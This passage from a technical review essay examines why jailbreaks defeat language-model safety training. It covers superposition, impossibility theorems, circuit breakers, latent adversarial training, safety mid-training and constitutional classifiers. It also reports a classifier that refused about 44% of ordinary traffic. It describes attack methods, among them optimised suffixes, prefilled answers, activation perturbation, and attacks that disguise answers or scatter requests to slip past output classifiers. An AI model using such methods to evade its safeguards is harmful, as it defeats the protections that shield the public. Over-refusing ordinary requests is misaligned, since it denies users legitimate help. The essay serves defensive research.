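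The first intervention has a weakness because changing how often features occur also changes the inputs used to test the networks. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should hide the effect rather than create it. The second intervention avoids this problem because it changed superposition without changing how often features occurred.

Gorton and Lewis next looked at ResNet18, a standard image classifier, in versions that other researchers had trained to resist attacks of different sizes. Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so they estimated them with sparse autoencoders. The more robust the classifier, the more accurately the autoencoders rebuilt its activations from a given number of dictionary features. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they can think of no other explanation.

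If Ilyas and colleagues are right, training against attacks should make a classifier drop fragile features, and the remaining activations would be simpler and easier to rebuild even if interference had never caused any errors. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) also consider the measure too indirect for firm conclusions. They cite a 2025 study by Bereska and colleagues that estimated the number of features differently and found that it could rise as networks became more robust.

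Gorton and Lewis also counted the dictionary features that adversarial images activate. In the last stage of ResNet18, an ordinary image activated about 126 features, and an image from a strong, multi-step attack activated about 351. We would expect this increase if attacks combine many small contributions. But images from a weaker, one-step attack activated only 128, and the larger count could instead arise because the autoencoder represents unusual inputs poorly.

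Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they have no way to vary superposition in a real network. They could therefore test whether making ResNet18 more robust reduces superposition, but not whether reducing superposition makes ResNet18 more robust. Only the second test would show whether superposition causes the vulnerability.

### What interference predicts about attacks

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, work out which attacks should succeed if interference is responsible. Their study first appeared in October 2025. They trained simple networks to pick the class with the most evidence in the input, after squeezing the input through a layer with fewer dimensions than there were classes. To change the answer from class j to class k, the most effective small change is

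$$\delta \propto W^{\top}(w_k - w_j)$$

where W is the matrix that compresses the input, and each w is the direction along which the network reads one class.

A small example explains why adversarial changes look like noise. Suppose a network measures the evidence for class 1 along (1, 0) and for class 2 along (0, 1). The best attack from class 1 to class 2 then pushes the activations along (−1, 1). If the network measures the evidence for class 3 along (0.71, 0.71), this push doesn't change it. If it measures that evidence along (0.71, −0.71), the dot product with the push is −1.41, so the attack also lowers the evidence for class 3, although class 3 has nothing to do with the intended change.

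An ordinary search found attacks that closely matched the formula's predictions, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, the network stored the classes at right angles, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

Stevinson and colleagues also tested whether attacks transfer between networks trained from different random starting points. When the inputs were independent, each network could arrange the classes differently, and attacks transferred only 5% of the time. Strongly correlated inputs led the networks to nearly the same arrangement, and the transfer rate rose to 98%. Rotating all of a network's directions together did not change the best attack, which fits the neighbour overlap that Angell and colleagues measured.

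This result bears on whether attacks transfer because networks share representations or because they behave similarly. Similar behaviour on ordinary inputs was not enough, since all the networks did the same task with over 95% accuracy, yet attacks seldom transferred between those with different arrangements. However, the researchers changed the arrangement by changing the training data, so the networks may also have differed in ways that accuracy doesn't capture.

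The evidence from larger image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues added a narrow layer just before the final step of a vision transformer and varied its width. They then compared each attack's side effects on unrelated classes with the side effects that interference in that layer predicts. These are the results for CIFAR-10:

| Dimensions for ten classes | Correlation with predicted side effects | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under attack |
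|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

When the layer was narrow, interference predicted the form of the attacks well. Widening the layer from two dimensions to ten removed most of the interference between classes but barely improved accuracy under attack. Stevinson and colleagues argue from this that the vulnerability doesn't come from a general lack of capacity. The results also suggest that interference in this layer wasn't the main weakness. Earlier layers may still have had a lot of interference, which the experiment didn't measure.

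Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary, since an attack will exploit whichever weakness needs the smallest change. Gorton and Lewis go further, suggesting that superposition may be the primary cause. Stevinson and colleagues also disagree with Ilyas and colleagues about what makes a feature fragile. They argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with the directions that decide the answer. The two accounts are still compatible, because patterns in the data influence how a network arranges its features.

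### The cost of reducing superposition

Superposition lets a network use far more features than it has dimensions, so removing it would greatly reduce the number of features the network could use. For example, a toy network with 20 dimensions and 100 features to represent can store only 20 of them at right angles, which would leave out the other 80. Elhage and colleagues predicted that robust models would perform worse for this reason. Gorton and Lewis argue that if superposition is a primary cause of adversarial examples, the trade-off between robustness and capacity is unavoidable.

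The trade-off may be milder in practice. Shi and colleagues report that Bereska and colleagues found that training against attacks reduced the number of features when the task was complex or the network small, but could increase it when a simple task left spare capacity. Developers also may not need to protect every feature. When Stevinson and colleagues forced one class direction to stay at right angles to all the others, attacks between the remaining classes did not affect that class's inputs.

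For a language model, this suggests separating only the features that control refusal from the rest. Reserving ten of 4,096 dimensions would use about 0.2% of a layer. But a model computes its estimate of harm over many layers, and interference in an early layer could corrupt that estimate before it reached the reserved dimensions.

### From images to jailbreaks

Persona-style jailbreaks aren't much like adversarial images. They are meaningful text, and the features they activate, such as fiction or a role, really are present in the prompt. The attacker also doesn't have to keep the change small, since a prompt can run to several pages. Competing objectives can explain why the model complies even if unrelated features don't interfere with each other. A model might store fiction and harmlessness in overlapping directions because they often occur together in its training data. This single large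 overlap would reflect a real pattern in text and have little in common with 100 tiny overlaps that happen to add up.

Optimised suffixes fit the interference explanation better, because the search can combine many small effects that together weaken the refusal direction. But interference isn't the only possible explanation. The suffix that Arditi and colleagues traced in detail worked partly by drawing attention heads away from the harmful words, which doesn't require stored features to overlap.

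No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied superposition in a language model and measured the effect on jailbreaks. Stevinson and colleagues only conjecture that their results apply to large models. They reason that larger models have more dimensions but also learn more features, so superposition should persist.

In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) come closest to testing whether adversarial suffixes work through many small contributions to a model's activations. They inserted a sparse autoencoder into a middle layer of each of six open-weight models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. The autoencoder replaced each activation vector with one rebuilt from a limited number of dictionary features. If suffixes depend on many small contributions, dropping those contributions should make the suffixes less effective.

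Adding the autoencoder lowered the median success rate of optimised suffixes from 55.0% to 19.05%. The paper is inconsistent about how these suffixes were made. One passage describes them as optimised against the protected models, and another as carried over from the unprotected ones, which would be a much easier test for the defence to pass. A separate experiment on Gemma 2 9B clearly used suffixes made for the unprotected model. They worked on 77.3% of requests without the autoencoder, 21.2% when it kept about 310 features and 0.9% when it kept about 11.

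Ready-made jailbreak prompts, which didn't rely on a search against the model, were less affected. Their average success rate fell from 23.2% to 16.0% according to one automated judge and from 44.8% to 41.4% according to another. You would expect this difference if interference matters more for optimised suffixes than for jailbreaks in ordinary language.

But Saiyed and colleagues didn't measure superposition, and a suffix tuned to one model's exact activations might stop working after almost any distortion of them. Compressing the activations by the same amount without separating them into features would help show whether the faint features were responsible. Saiyed and colleagues also found that suffixes made on different models activated many of the same dictionary features (an overlap of 0.36, compared with 0.09 for random text). Shared fragile features could explain the overlap as easily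 as shared interference.

Researchers could test interference more directly by measuring how much each feature that a suffix changes contributes to its effect on the refusal direction. If interference explains the effect, many features unrelated to harm should each contribute a little. The available evidence slightly favours a few large contributions instead. Kumar and Ahuja restored refusal by resetting a handful of features, although this may have undone only part of the effect, just enough for the model to refuse. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that certain tokens in a suffix were especially influential and affected refusal features in much the same way as suppressing the features for harm.

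The missing causal experiment is feasible with small language models. Researchers could train several models with different layer widths from scratch on the same text, then give them identical safety training. They would have to adjust other parts of the wider models to keep overall ability about equal, and check that the wider layers reduced superposition. If optimised suffixes work because of interference, they should be less effective against the models with wider layers, while persona-style jailbreaks should work about equally well against all of them.

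## Whether training can repair the representations

The case for putting safeguards outside the model assumes that training does not remove the weakness that makes jailbreaks possible. Two research groups have proved that, under certain conditions, attackers can find jailbreaks even after safety training, which seems to support this assumption. Other researchers have tried to train the weakness away by changing how a model represents harmful text or what it learns before safety training.

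### A proof that some prompt always works

A model that rarely misbehaves can still give way to the right prompt. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved this for models that meet three conditions. They give every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and measure a model's behaviour by the average score of the next sentence it produces. They then write the model's probabilities for whole texts as a mixture:

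$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad component before anyone enters a prompt. The components could correspond to different sources of training text, such as abusive and polite forums. The conditions are:

- **The bad component exists.** Its weight α is above zero, however small.
- **It stays bad.** After every possible prompt, its average score is at most γ, a negative number.
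- **The components stay distinguishable.** However much text the bad component has already produced, its predictions for the next sentence differ from those of the good component by an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of more than β.

For any ε above zero, there is then a prompt s after which the whole model's average score B(s) is almost as low as γ:

$$B(s) < \gamma + \varepsilon, \qquad |s| = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

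where |s| is the length of the prompt in sentences.

The proof builds the prompt from text that the bad component would write. Such text works as evidence about which component is producing the conversation, and it changes their relative weights:

$$\frac{\text{weight of } P_-}{\text{weight of } P_+} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \cdot \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

Each sentence typically multiplies this ratio by at least e^β. If α is one in a million and β is 5, each sentence multiplies the ratio by about 148, and the bad component has a weight of about 2% after two sentences, 77% after three, and 99.8% after four. If α were a thousand times smaller, the attacker would need only about 1.4 more sentences. Choosing the best of 100 answers with a perfect scorer would add less than one sentence, although this estimate doesn't apply to a filter that can reject all 100.

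Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B Chat. They trained a copy of the model to make disagreeable statements, used it as a stand-in for the bad component, and fed its text to the original model. About three sentences were enough to change the original model's behaviour, and a standard system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. But being disagreeable is very different from giving instructions for a crime, so the experiment illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how easily it defeats refusal.

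### What the proof needs

The proof fails if α is zero. This can happen even though language models normally give every text some probability, because the bad component has to stay bad, not just produce an occasional bad sentence. Suppose a model's next sentence is bad at most 10% of the time, whatever text came before. The probability of ten bad sentences in a row is then at most one in ten billion, and it approaches zero as the run gets longer. A component that always misbehaves produces a bad run of any length with probability 1, so its weight α can't exceed the whole model's probability of such a run. α must therefore be zero.

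The theorem therefore applies to models that tend to continue bad behaviour once it has started. Shallow alignment describes a similar tendency, and training a model to recover from a harmful opening directly counters that tendency. The recovery training described earlier only partly succeeded, but the theorem doesn't show that better training would also fail.

Wolf and colleagues show that the distinguishability condition can be relaxed: the difference between the components can shrink as the prompt grows, as long as it shrinks slowly enough. If it falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the prompt's length, a change that would otherwise have taken three sentences takes at most nine. If it falls so fast that the total evidence stays finite, even an endless prompt might not overcome a small α. A limit on prompt length could also protect a model with a very small α.

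Safety training may lower α but raise β. Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was five times larger in the chat model than in a model without safety training, on the two behaviours they tested. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish from good behaviour, so that an attacker needs fewer sentences to bring it out, but they leave the question open.

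### A statistical argument

In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) reach a similar conclusion by treating a model's possible answers as points in a space of probabilities. They divide a prompt into a concept (what it asks about) and a query (the wording around it). An attacker can change the query but not the concept.

For a harmful concept, suppose the model has n possible answers, of which H are harmful. Its response to a prompt is a list of n probabilities. Su and colleagues count a prompt as a jailbreak if the harmful answers have a total probability of at least p, a small threshold. They assume that safety training leaves the harmful answers possible, and that rewording the query can move the list of probabilities a distance of up to ε towards the harmful region. The attacker then succeeds with a probability of at least

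$$1 - \gamma_s\bigl(1-\Phi(a)\bigr), \qquad a \approx \frac{H - 1 - (n-1)p}{\sqrt{(n-1)p(1-p)}} + \sqrt{n-1}\,\varepsilon$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. This is a probability over the different models that training might have produced. The factor γₛ (unrelated to Wolf's γ) measures how strongly training concentrates those models in the safe region beyond the attacker's reach, compared with spreading them evenly over all possible lists. The more harmful answers there are, or the further the attacker can move the probabilities, the stronger the guarantee.

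Good safety training can make γₛ enormous. Suppose there are 1,001 possible answers, 101 of them harmful, and p is 1%. When the request is direct, the trained model always gives one stock refusal at least 99.9% of the probability, so harmful answers start with at most 0.1%. If rewording can move only 0.5 percentage points of probability, every jailbreak fails. The formula is consistent with this, since it gives no guarantee of a jailbreak. The factor 1 − Φ(a) is around 10⁻¹⁸¹, but confining the models to such a small region makes γₛ at least 10³⁰⁰⁰, so the guaranteed probability is far below zero.

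If rewording could move a whole percentage point of probability onto harmful answers, every jailbreak attempt with the best wording would succeed, and this would be clear without the theorem. The important question is how far rewording can move the probabilities after training. Su and colleagues assume this distance instead of deriving it, and better training might reduce it.

In slides on the paper, Su and colleagues limit their impossibility claim to current safety training based on human preferences. They also propose improving that training by changing the penalty for drifting from the original model. For harmful requests, the new penalty compares the trained model with the original model's response to a safer version of the same request. If the safer wording cuts the original model's odds of complying rather than refusing by a factor of 100, the ideal trained model's odds fall by the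 same factor.

This lowered the average success rate of eleven attacks from 42.0% to 37.0% on one set of harmful requests and from 28.4% to 20.9% on another. These gains are modest, and most of the attacks still often worked. A score for conversation quality fell from 6.8 to 6.6 out of 10.

### Probabilities are not representations

Both theorems concern the probabilities that a model assigns to text, not its representations. They would apply equally to two networks with the same probabilities and completely different activations, such as the network and its rotated copy in the theory of Gupta and colleagues.

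Separately from their proof, Wolf and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of two Llama models. It distinguished good statements from bad ones with an average accuracy of about 95% across 100 behaviours. This result makes their division into good and bad components more plausible, but it is an association, in the sense of Joshi and colleagues, and the theorem doesn't depend on it.

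If the theorems' conditions held for every useful model, jailbreaks would be unavoidable and neither explanation would be right. If training can prevent a model from meeting those conditions, the theorems don't show whether it must change the encoding to do so.

In slides on their paper, Wolf and colleagues suggest that changing a model's weights or activations might remedy the weakness of a model with frozen weights. But a developer who then freezes the new weights has a frozen model again, so the change helps only if the new model no longer meets the conditions, or meets them only with prompts too long to use.

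### Circuit breakers

A defence can be part of post-training and also change a model's representations, since "post-training" only means training that happens after pretraining. Ordinary refusal training evaluates the text a model produces, and Du and colleagues found that ordinary post-training left the model's representations of facts largely intact. But developers can also train the activations directly at this stage.

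Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, did this with two sets of text. One contained harmful answers. The other contained ordinary conversations and harmless requests that look harmful, and for Llama 3 it also contained refusals. They compared the model in training with a frozen copy of the original and minimised

$$c_s \max\left(0,\; \frac{h(x_s)\cdot h_0(x_s)}{\lVert h(x_s)\rVert \, \lVert h_0(x_s)\rVert}\right) + c_r \,\lVert h(x_r) - h_0(x_r)\rVert$$

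where h₀ gives the original activations, h gives the new ones, x with subscript s is a harmful text and x with subscript r is one to leave alone. The fraction is the cosine similarity between the old and new activations. Minimising it turns the activations on harmful text until they are at right angles to the original ones, while the other term keeps the activations on ordinary text where they were. At the start of training only the harmful text counts, and by the end the two weights are equal.

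Suppose a model has two activations, and a harmful answer originally produced the values (3, 4). Changing them to (4, 3) leaves a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, so the penalty is still high. Changing them to (4, −3) reduces the penalty to zero. The later layers learned to continue the harmful answer from activations like (3, 4) and can't continue it properly from (4, −3), so the answer becomes incoherent or turns into a refusal.

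The training has to trigger the model's harmful processing, which is difficult when the model reliably refuses harmful requests. For such models, Zou and colleagues removed the requests from the training examples and kept only the harmful answers. The table gives some results for Llama 3 8B Instruct, with attack success rates in percent.

| Test | Original model | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
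| Harmful requests without an attack | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Prompts refined by another language model (PAIR) | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| Optimised suffixes | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Prefilled answers | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Direct changes to activations | 91.2 | 8.7 |
| Average of all ten tests | 38.1 | 3.8 |
| Conversation quality (out of 10) | 8.05 | 8.00 |
| Average score on a set of ability tests | 68.8 | 68.3 |

Circuit-breaker training lowered the average attack success rate on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 76.7% to 9.8%. Another version of Mistral, trained against optimised suffixes, averaged 31.7%. It resisted those suffixes slightly better than the circuit-breaker model but was much weaker against most other attacks.

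Attackers can often defeat a particular defence by adapting their methods to it. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, defeated circuit breakers by altering the model's input vectors directly, which ordinary chat users can't do.

Circuit breakers act on the model's representation of a harmful answer rather than of a disguised request, so the training doesn't have to teach the model that the request is harmful. The model can fail to detect any harm in a persona-style jailbreak, begin to comply, and stop only when its own text becomes harmful. This helps the defence work against unfamiliar attacks, because harmful answers vary less than the prompts that lead to them. But this success doesn't show that training has repaired the model's failure to encode the harmfulness of some requests in a usable form, which is the flaw that the representation-level explanation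 describes.

### Latent adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training finds prompts that defeat a model and trains the model to refuse them. Latent adversarial training disturbs the model's activations instead. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, divide the network into early layers f, which turn a prompt x into activations, and later layers g, which turn the activations into an answer. For each harmful request, a search first finds the disturbance δ, up to a fixed size, that makes a harmful answer ỹ most likely:

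$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} \; \mathcal{L}\bigl(g(f(x)+\delta),\, \tilde{y}\bigr)$$

The loss is low when the answer is likely. Training then adjusts the model's parameters θ so that it gives the refusal y despite the disturbance:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum \mathcal{L}\bigl(g(f(x)+\delta^*),\, y\bigr)$$

In practice, the researchers disturbed four layers at once, and only at the tokens of the prompt.

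Any jailbreak, however it is written, has to work through the model's activations. A developer who trained the model to refuse throughout a region around each harmful request would therefore stop every jailbreak whose activations fell within that region, including kinds that nobody had invented yet. But a long persona-style prompt might move the activations far outside the region. Harmless requests might also fall inside it, and the model would then refuse them too, as the earlier inequality between refusal and distance implies.

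Sheshadri and colleagues used Llama 3 8B Instruct to compare the method with refusal training alone. The latent version also perturbed the vectors for the input tokens. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Original | Refusal training alone | With latent adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts refined by another language model | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilled answers | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
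| Optimised suffixes | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many harmful examples plus an optimised suffix | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Answers to harmless requests | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |

Refusal training alone accounts for most of the improvement on three of the four attacks. It raised the success rate of the fourth, which only the latent version reduced. The model answered 99.8% of the harmless requests even though they resembled the harmful ones in style, which is good evidence that the region around harmful requests contained few of them. The main measured drawback was a 2.5-point drop on the exam questions.

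The method took about nine times as much computation as refusal training alone, while training against optimised suffixes took more than 6,500 times as much on Llama 2. Sheshadri and colleagues found some prompts by hand that could still jailbreak the Llama 3 model.

Latent adversarial training doesn't necessarily change the encoding. The later layers could learn to refuse over a wider range of activations while the early layers keep producing the same ones. If so, the improvement supports the surface-level explanation, because better safety training would have worked without changing the encoding. Comparing the early layers' activations before and after training would help settle this.

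Researchers have continued to disturb models' internals during training. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), for example, removes the refusal direction at random. But the results for circuit breakers and latent adversarial training come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and attacks known in 2024, so they are weak evidence of how well either method would protect the largest models of 2026.

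### Filtering what the model reads

Developers can also remove harmful material from the pretraining data, before a model has learned to answer harmful requests. If Wolf and colleagues' bad component comes from particular sources of text, leaving out those sources should reduce its weight.

Su and colleagues' theory gives a similar reason for filtering. They proved a limit on how far a pretrained model's answers to harmful prompts can differ from those in the world that its training data reflect. The limit is roughly the model's overall error divided by the share of harmful prompts in the data. Suppose the overall error is 0.02, on a scale where 0 means identical answers and 1 means no overlap. If 10% of the prompts are harmful, the difference is at most 0.2, so the model must have learned much of the harmful material. If filtering cuts the share to 1%, the limit rises to 2. Since no difference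 can exceed 1, the theorem then no longer implies that the model learned the material, though it may have.

Filtering training data mainly removes knowledge. If it works, a jailbroken model agrees to help but gives a useless answer. This makes the jailbreak less useful to the attacker, but it doesn't make the model better at recognising disguised requests. Filtering may even make the model worse at recognising them, because a model that has read nothing about a danger will find that danger harder to notice. Filtering can also fail, because a model may work out dangerous information from harmless science, and an attacker can put the missing facts in the prompt.

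Safety-focused pretraining instead adds text about harm and how to respond to it. *Beyond Safe Data* reported that regular safety reflections in pretraining made attacks on a base model much less successful. A study from October 2026 tested how well that advantage survives the rest of training.

### Safety mid-training

Mid-training comes between pretraining and post-training. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of text. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used this stage to teach safety and general reasoning together in *Safety Mid-Training*. They argue that both require a model to understand what someone wants, apply relevant knowledge and consider the consequences of an answer. For example, knowing how account logins work helps a model both to recover a user's account and to notice when someone is trying to get into another person's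 account.

The researchers started with 185,000 prompts, a quarter of them unsafe. For each prompt, the base model wrote a structured document covering the goal, relevant knowledge, constraints, possible consequences and best response. It then wrote its reasoning and an answer. A larger model checked the results against a reference answer and rejected poor ones. The researchers then trained the base model to predict all of the tokens in the accepted texts, about 200 million in total.

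Before any further training, the average attack success rate on Qwen3 8B fell from 25.4% to 4.9%, and the average score on general tasks rose from 70.3 to 77.1. These figures overstate the method's benefit, because part of the mid-training text was in chat format and so taught the model to answer questions as well as to refuse. A fairer comparison fine-tunes every model afterwards on about 10,000 examples, with either half of them or none of them about safety.

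| Training of Qwen3 8B before fine-tuning | Attack success after mixed fine-tuning | Attack success after general fine-tuning | General tasks after general fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 11.6% | 70.7 |
| Data from Safety Pretraining (2025) | 5.0% | 15.9% | 76.3 |
| Data from Alignment Pretraining (2026) | 4.6% | 18.0% | 76.8 |
| Safety mid-training | 3.4% | 5.1% | 78.2 |

Zhao and colleagues trained existing Qwen models on 2.7 billion and 1.3 billion tokens from the two earlier projects. After general fine-tuning, these models were easier to attack than a model with no early safety training, so early intervention doesn't guarantee lasting protection. But this wasn't a full test of safety-focused pretraining, because they didn't pretrain new models from scratch.

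The protection from mid-training also survived reinforcement learning. On Qwen3 4B, leaving safety out of reinforcement learning reduced the safety score by 13.2 points for the ordinary base model and by 1.4 points for the mid-trained one. This protection would help developers who adapt a model for harmless purposes, but the result doesn't show whether it would survive deliberate attempts to train it away.

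The study also varied the share of unsafe prompts in the mid-training data. Attack success remained high with no unsafe prompts and fell to zero when all the prompts were unsafe, but in the latter case the model also refused far more harmless requests and did worse on general tasks. The 25% share gave the best balance.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on the same reasoning texts in two ways. Attack success was 22.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 7.5% after mid-training. They attribute much of the benefit to the stage at which the model learns from the data, but both runs started from the same base model, so neither came earlier than the other. The difference probably comes from the training method, such as whether the model also learned to predict the prompts. If so, developers might get the same benefit by changing their ordinary fine-tuning.

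The tests used established collections of harmful requests and jailbreak prompts, and attacks designed for the mid-trained models could succeed more often. Some training prompts were jailbreaks labelled by strategy, so the improvement could come from wider training coverage, as the surface-level explanation would predict, or from a better encoding of harm. We can't tell which from attack success rates alone.

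### What a successful repair would show

Training produces a model's representations, so further training may be able to repair flaws in them. Circuit breakers show that a short period of training after pretraining can drastically change a model's activations on harmful text while leaving most of its abilities intact. Training safeguards into a model's parameters can therefore change its representations, although the evidence suggests that ordinary refusal training often leaves them as they were.

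Success with such a defence wouldn't prove that the original fault was in the representations. A circuit breaker can interrupt a harmful answer whether the model failed to represent the request as harmful or represented it as harmful and complied anyway. To show that training had repaired the representations, researchers would have to find that disguised harmful requests were now represented more like plain harmful requests and less like harmless ones, and that the model refused more of them as a result.

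Circuit breakers also test the link that Angell and colleagues draw between similarity and transfer. Their 20 models included no pair with nearly the same encoding of harmless text but very different safety training. The original Llama 3 8B and its circuit-breaker version are probably such a pair, because the training deliberately kept activations on ordinary conversations close to the original ones. Zou and colleagues' attacks included one that reuses prompts prepared on other models. Its success rate was 17.4% on the original model and 2.1% on the defended one.

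Nobody appears to have measured how many nearest neighbours these two models share on harmless instructions. If the overlap is as high as the training suggests, similar representations of harmless text aren't enough for jailbreaks to transfer. That would also weaken the argument that an attacker can always develop jailbreaks on an imitation trained on a model's harmless answers. The imitation would learn how the defended model handles harmless requests, which the circuit breakers barely changed, and might learn nothing about how it handles harmful ones.

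## Whether safeguards outside the model avoid the problem

Training can change a model's representations, but some attacks still worked on models with circuit breakers or safety mid-training. Developers can also run separate programs that screen prompts and answers. Angell and colleagues give three reasons for preferring these external safeguards:

- The answering model no longer has to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness while it writes, because another program does the screening.
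- Checking an answer once it exists may be easier than never producing a harmful one.
- Developers can audit, adjust and replace the safeguard without retraining the model.

None of these reasons requires a flaw in learned representations. Separating screening from answering is a remedy for competing objectives, which Wei and colleagues attribute to safety training. The remedy Angell and colleagues propose could therefore work even if they are wrong about the cause, but only if jailbreaks that work on the model usually fail on the safeguard.

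### How constitutional classifiers work

The example Angell and colleagues recommend comes from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a "constitution", a list of plain-English rules that sorts content into permitted and forbidden categories. In their example for chemical weapons, the rules permit explaining high-school chemistry and forbid purifying restricted chemicals.

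A model without safety training then writes requests in every category, along with harmless and harmful answers. Software creates more examples by translating these, rewording them and putting them inside known kinds of jailbreak, while another program generates new attacks. The researchers add ordinary harmless text so that the classifiers also learn what to let through. If a new danger appears, they can edit the rules and generate new examples.

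They use this data to fine-tune two language models as classifiers. The input classifier reads the prompt and also learns to block prompts that try to set up a code for the answer. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold.

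One high estimate is enough to stop an answer for good, so by the later part of training the researchers score the output classifier on its highest estimate so far:

$$p_t = \max_{\tau \le t} \sigma(z_\tau)$$

Here z is the classifier's raw score at a token, and σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. If the estimates for three tokens are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, training treats them as 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7. With a threshold of 0.6, the system would stop at the second token. The classifier therefore learns not to raise a false alarm early in a harmless answer.

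### The first red-teaming results

To test the classifiers, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 183 actively took part. Participants looked for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed answers to the great majority of harmful questions in a field, and could earn up to $15,000 for a report. The test had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and an answer counted if it scored at least half as high as answers from a model without safeguards.

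The attackers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions. Nine contained answers to more than six, but none had more than five answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. One apparent universal jailbreak turned out to exploit a software bug that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

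The researchers later replayed a random sample of the attackers' prompts against different combinations of defences.

| System | Attack success |
|---|---|
| No safety training | About 16% |
| Safety training | About 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Even without safety training, only 16% of the prompts worked, probably because attackers had changed the meaning of many requests to get them past the classifiers. This makes the sample a poor measure of safety training in general, but it shows that the classifiers stopped most of the attacks that safety training missed.

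However, the system also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, using smaller classifiers and a constitution that covered only chemical weapons. It blocked over 95% of a prepared collection of jailbreaks, compared with 14% for safety training alone. The collection included kinds of attack that were absent from the classifiers' training. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the new version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Running it took 23.7% more computation.

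The two main results describe different systems. The version that resisted thousands of hours of human red-teaming was too strict to use, and the practical version was tested only automatically.

Sharma and colleagues argue that even an imperfect safeguard helps when a harmful project has many steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This calculation assumes that success at one step doesn't make success at another more likely. That assumption fails for a universal jailbreak, because the same method works at nearly every step.

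### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses found in further testing of the original design. Some attacks scattered a harmful request through harmless text and had the model reassemble it. Others made the model disguise its answer so that the output classifier couldn't interpret it without also seeing the prompt. Two attacks of this general type lowered Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49% in one case and 32.3% in the other. The difference suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy even less.

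Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. This took more compute, so they added a smaller classifier that checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the larger classifier. In the final version, the first check is a probe that reads the guarded model's activations.

The table compares the four systems. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got at least half the detail an unguarded model would give on more than five of eight questions.

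| System | Attempts by red-teamers | Serious vulnerabilities | Computing cost (original = 100) | Refusals of ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Cost fell sharply, but the evidence of better security is weaker than it looks. At the original system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average. If attempts were independent, there would still be one or none by chance about 12% of the time at that rate. The researchers also changed the rewards and half of the questions between campaigns.

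Most of the improvement in the refusal rate came from something other than the new design. Cunningham and colleagues emphasise the fall from the 0.38% reported in 2025 to 0.05%, but the rate for their own rebuilt version of the older design was only 0.073%.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a jailbreak that made the model answer all eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The paid programme had also found no such jailbreak for the two-stage version, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that version, using substantial effort and automated tools. A paid programme's failure to find a universal jailbreak therefore does not prove that none exists.

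### Screening with the model's own activations

The probe takes the activations from every layer at each token, joins them into one long vector h and calculates

$$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot h_t + b)$$

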